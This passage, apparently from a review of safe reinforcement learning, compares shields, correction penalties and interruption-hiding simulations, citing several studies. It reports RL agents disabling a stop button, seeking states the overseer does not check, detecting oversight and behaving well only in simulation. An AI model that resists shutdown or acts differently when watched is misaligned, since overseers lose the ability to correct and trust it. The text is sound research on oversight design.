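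If the shield stays on at deployment, there is a good theoretical case for not telling the agent it was corrected. Oh and colleagues prove their optimality result for an agent that remains unaware of the filter. Such an agent can still learn to avoid corrections that interfere with its task. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for competitive games with a policy that observes only the filter's effects on the game, and the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The same filter stays on at deployment.

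Not telling the agent about corrections also keeps its policy from depending on the overseer's signals. The robot on the two-stretch trip has learned that no flag means a dry road. If the overseer is absent from the start, the flag never comes on, and the robot drives fast in the rain. Its average on the second stretch falls from 6 to (10 − 20) / 2 = −5. A designer could fix this by adding a separate input that shows whether the overseer is on duty, but that input would also tell a robot with a faulty reward function when it can misbehave without being corrected.

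However, an agent that isn't told about corrections can still come to rely on the overseer's *actions*. A robot whose overseer turned every crossing into a detour became more likely to propose crossing, even with no flag or penalty. The agent may also be able to tell when the overseer acts, because corrections still change the rewards and the next states. In the example with ten junctions, a robot that remembered its proposals and noticed that it was still at the kerb could run the same test without a flag.

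### When a correction ends the episode

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) shows how a penalty can prepare an agent to work alone. Its method, SAILR, compares each action the agent proposes with the choice of a backup policy. If the proposal is riskier by more than a set margin, the backup policy takes over. The agent's training data then include the blocked proposal, a reward of −1 and the end of the episode, but none of the backup's actions or rewards.

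Ordinary rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. An agent that makes only permitted proposals therefore earns at least 0 from any point on, while a blocked proposal earns −1 and nothing afterwards, so the best policy never makes a blocked proposal. This argument requires at least one permitted action in every state. Otherwise, the agent might choose a route that always ends in a correction if the rewards along the way outweigh the penalty.

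Suppose training produces a policy whose return, including penalties, is within ε of the best possible. Let *p* be the size of the penalty and *P*\* the probability that the overseer would interrupt the best policy for the original task. Wagener and colleagues prove that when the learned policy runs without the overseer,

return lost ≤ (*p* + 1/(1 − γ)) *P*\* + ε

added probability of failure ≤ ε / *p*

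The first line compares the learned policy with the best policy for the original task, and the second compares it with its own supervised behaviour. The discount factor γ gives early steps more weight in both probabilities.

With γ = 0.99, the return can be as high as 100. If *P*\* is 1% and *p* is 1, the policy loses at most 1.01 + ε. If the policy is within 1% of the maximum return, so that ε is 1, the safety bound on the added probability of failure is also 1, which guarantees nothing. A penalty of 20 would lower the safety bound to 0.05 and raise the maximum loss only to 1.2 + ε. But a large penalty may make training less stable, which might leave the policy further from the optimum.

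Wagener and colleagues trained PPO agents with this method on simulated robotics tasks. The agents violated constraints far less often during training than agents trained with standard safe-learning methods, and their final policies worked safely without the overseer. But the theorem assumes that the overseer applies its rule in every state. If the overseer checked only some states, the penalty would again give the agent a reason to seek out the unchecked ones.

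### Penalties in the game of *Snake*

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compared shields that penalise blocked actions with shields that don't, then tested the policies with the shield removed. The agent controlled one snake in a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples or cut off its opponent. At every crossing, the shield calculated how likely each corridor was to end in a collision within a limited number of steps, assuming the agent made the safest choices from then on. It blocked the corridors whose risk exceeded a set limit.

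An *uninformed* shield only blocked actions. An *informed* shield also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action, including actions the agent would not have chosen. A strict shield blocked corridors with a collision risk above 1%, and a permissive one allowed risks of up to 50%.

In the main comparison, the reward function encouraged risky attacks on the other snake. The researchers trained agents with deep Q-learning, then ran each final policy for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

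| Shield during training | Tested without a shield | Tested with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 wins, average reward 78.1 | 913 wins, average reward 96.0 |
| Strict, uninformed | 698 wins, 39.1 | 906 wins, 93.3 |
| Strict, informed | 776 wins, 60.3 | 919 wins, 97.5 |
| Permissive, informed | 741 wins, 45.1 | 925 wins, 96.9 |

When tested without a shield, the uninformed agent won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. Training with penalties under the same strict shield recovered 78 of those wins. When the shield stayed on during testing, all four agents performed about equally well. The agent trained without a shield learned to avoid collisions by colliding during training, which is acceptable in a computer game but not for a delivery robot.

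Another agent, whose rewards favoured eating apples over attacking, also learned to avoid collisions best when trained without a shield. Penalties from the strict shield greatly reduced its collisions in unshielded tests, but those from the permissive shield did not help. A permissive shield blocks only very dangerous moves, so the agent is not penalised for moves with, say, a 30% risk.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties come too long before the danger. The shield blocks a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, so the agent receives −100 for the early move and never experiences the one that causes the crash. The shielded agents may also have had little practice in the tight positions the shield kept them out of. The table covers one trained policy per setting, so chance could account for some of the differences. None of this contradicts Wagener and colleagues'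 theorem, which guarantees safety only for policies very close to the optimum.

### What Atari agents forgot

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combined blocking with penalties in three Atari games. The events treated as catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders* and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and the agent's reward with a penalty. A neural network trained on these decisions then took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

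The agents caused no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. One *Road Runner* agent found inputs on which an early version of the blocking network failed.

Every agent that faced blocking throughout also received penalties, so the study doesn't show what the penalties added. It tested penalties alone in a reward-only baseline, where the agent received the penalty for a catastrophic action but nothing stopped the action from taking effect. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the highest return an agent could earn in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The learning program for *Space Invaders* limited all rewards to 1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes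 in each game. The reward-only agents caused far fewer, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any game.

Saunders and colleagues traced this in *Pong* to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier knowledge as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent data contain no penalties for going there. Training on other situations changes the shared parameters, which can make the forbidden move likely again. The agent then has to repeat the catastrophe to relearn how bad it is.

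To test this explanation, the researchers counted how often a trained *Pong* agent still attempted catastrophes while the network was blocking them. The table gives the average number of attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose its actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

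Random choice can't explain the attempts, because an agent that always took its most probable action made more of them while it was learning. Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. While the agent kept learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A designer who removes the overseer therefore has a good reason to stop training at the same time.

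Penalties can also make it harder to automate a human overseer, because the agent attempts fewer catastrophes for the automated overseer to learn from. In *Pong*, the person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, so collecting the 120 catastrophe examples in the training data took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

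### Penalties that are too weak or spread too far

A penalty has to outweigh the reward for risky behaviour. Brorholt and colleagues trained an unshielded baseline with penalties for safety violations. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a road with higher rewards but a small risk at every step. In another, it had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The baseline's final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes on the roads and 99.2% near the well. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalised outcomes, despite the large penalty. With their standard adaptive shield, 0% and about 4% of episodes were unsafe, but the average reward dropped from 9.57 to 5.12 on the roads and from 30.35 to 8.27 near the well. The differences in safety were much smaller in the other three environments.

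These penalties followed real violations, which are rare on the risky road. A penalty for each correction would come more often, because the overseer can correct a risky choice even when it causes no accident.

A penalty can also discourage an action where it would be acceptable. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses agents that learn from invalid actions without a mask. When an update makes an action less likely in one state, the network's shared features can make it very unlikely in states the agent hasn't visited, even if it is valid there. A delivery robot that learned not to cross at a busy junction might also stop crossing at traffic lights.

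Masking avoids these updates because the gradient for a forbidden action is zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* reports that masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that received penalties instead sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. Agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully after the researchers removed it, although this is a lower standard than behaving safely.

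### Hiding the interruption in a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) goes much further than silent correction by hiding the whole interruption from the agent. When someone presses the stop button, the system disconnects the agent from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same task. A person can then steer the real robot to safety while the agent continues to work and earn reward in the simulation. The agent loses no reward when interrupted, so it has no reason to disable the button.

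They argue that simpler kinds of concealment won't work. An agent that can't detect the button may still discover that locking a door leads to longer episodes and more reward. Compensating the agent for the reward it loses would require calculating the right amount and crediting it to the right states.

Riedl and Harrison's approach modifies the agent's observations, whereas under safe interruptibility the agent observes what really happens. Motherboard's *Google Researchers Have Come Up With an AI Kill Switch* quotes Orseau and Armstrong's explanation that they temporarily change the agent's behaviour "instead of modifying the observations received by the agent". Riedl and Harrison's agent pairs its proposed action with a *simulated* reward and next state, while the four records that Krasowski and colleagues compared all use the true next state. At the junction, an accurate simulation could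 provide the missing −20 without endangering anyone.

Returning the agent from the simulation to reality is difficult because a person may have moved the robot far from its work. Riedl and Harrison therefore copy the agent when the interruption ends. One copy keeps learning in the simulation, while the other controls the robot with a fixed policy. Once the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has observed, the program transfers the simulated copy's value estimates to the copy controlling the robot and deletes the simulated one.

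The experiment used Q-learning in a small grid world. The agent earned 10 points for each step in its work cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button and moved the agent away, but the agent could go to the button and disable it. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps.

| Interruptions | Disables the button | Reward the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 9,967 |
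| Only after training | No | 5,655 |
| During training, ordinary button | Yes | 9,945 |
| During training, simulation and gradual return | No | 9,967 |
| During training, simulation and immediate return | No | 9,758 |

With the simulation and the gradual return, the agent received the maximum reward, even though the robot spent 263 steps away from its work cell or on the way back. With an immediate return, the agent lost some reward on the way back, which still gave it a possible reason to disable the button. When the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the work cell, the agent with the immediate return disabled the button every time, while the agent with the gradual return did not.

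A street is harder to copy exactly than a grid world. Riedl and Harrison warn that the agent may learn to avoid interruptions if the simulated task is harder than the real one, and to seek them if it is easier. Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and people are often the reason for stopping a robot. Returning to the real task also requires a policy that can get back to a highly rewarding state. Riedl and Harrison have no general proof that a Q-learning agent will leave the button alone, and no safety guarantee for an agent that can inspect or change the code that switches its inputs.

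Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, object that the proposal applies only after someone has noticed a problem. By then, the system may already have done harm or learned something harmful, and the button cannot detect either. They also point out that the agent must never detect the switch, because even a slight effect on its expected reward could give it a reason to resist.

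Arnold and Scheutz would instead continually test the system's decisions in simulated scenarios, using a component built in below its ordinary software. But the system must not be able to recognise or influence these tests, so this approach also depends on concealment. Langlois and Everitt's agents could tell the simulation from reality, and those trained with evolution strategies learned to behave well only in the simulation.
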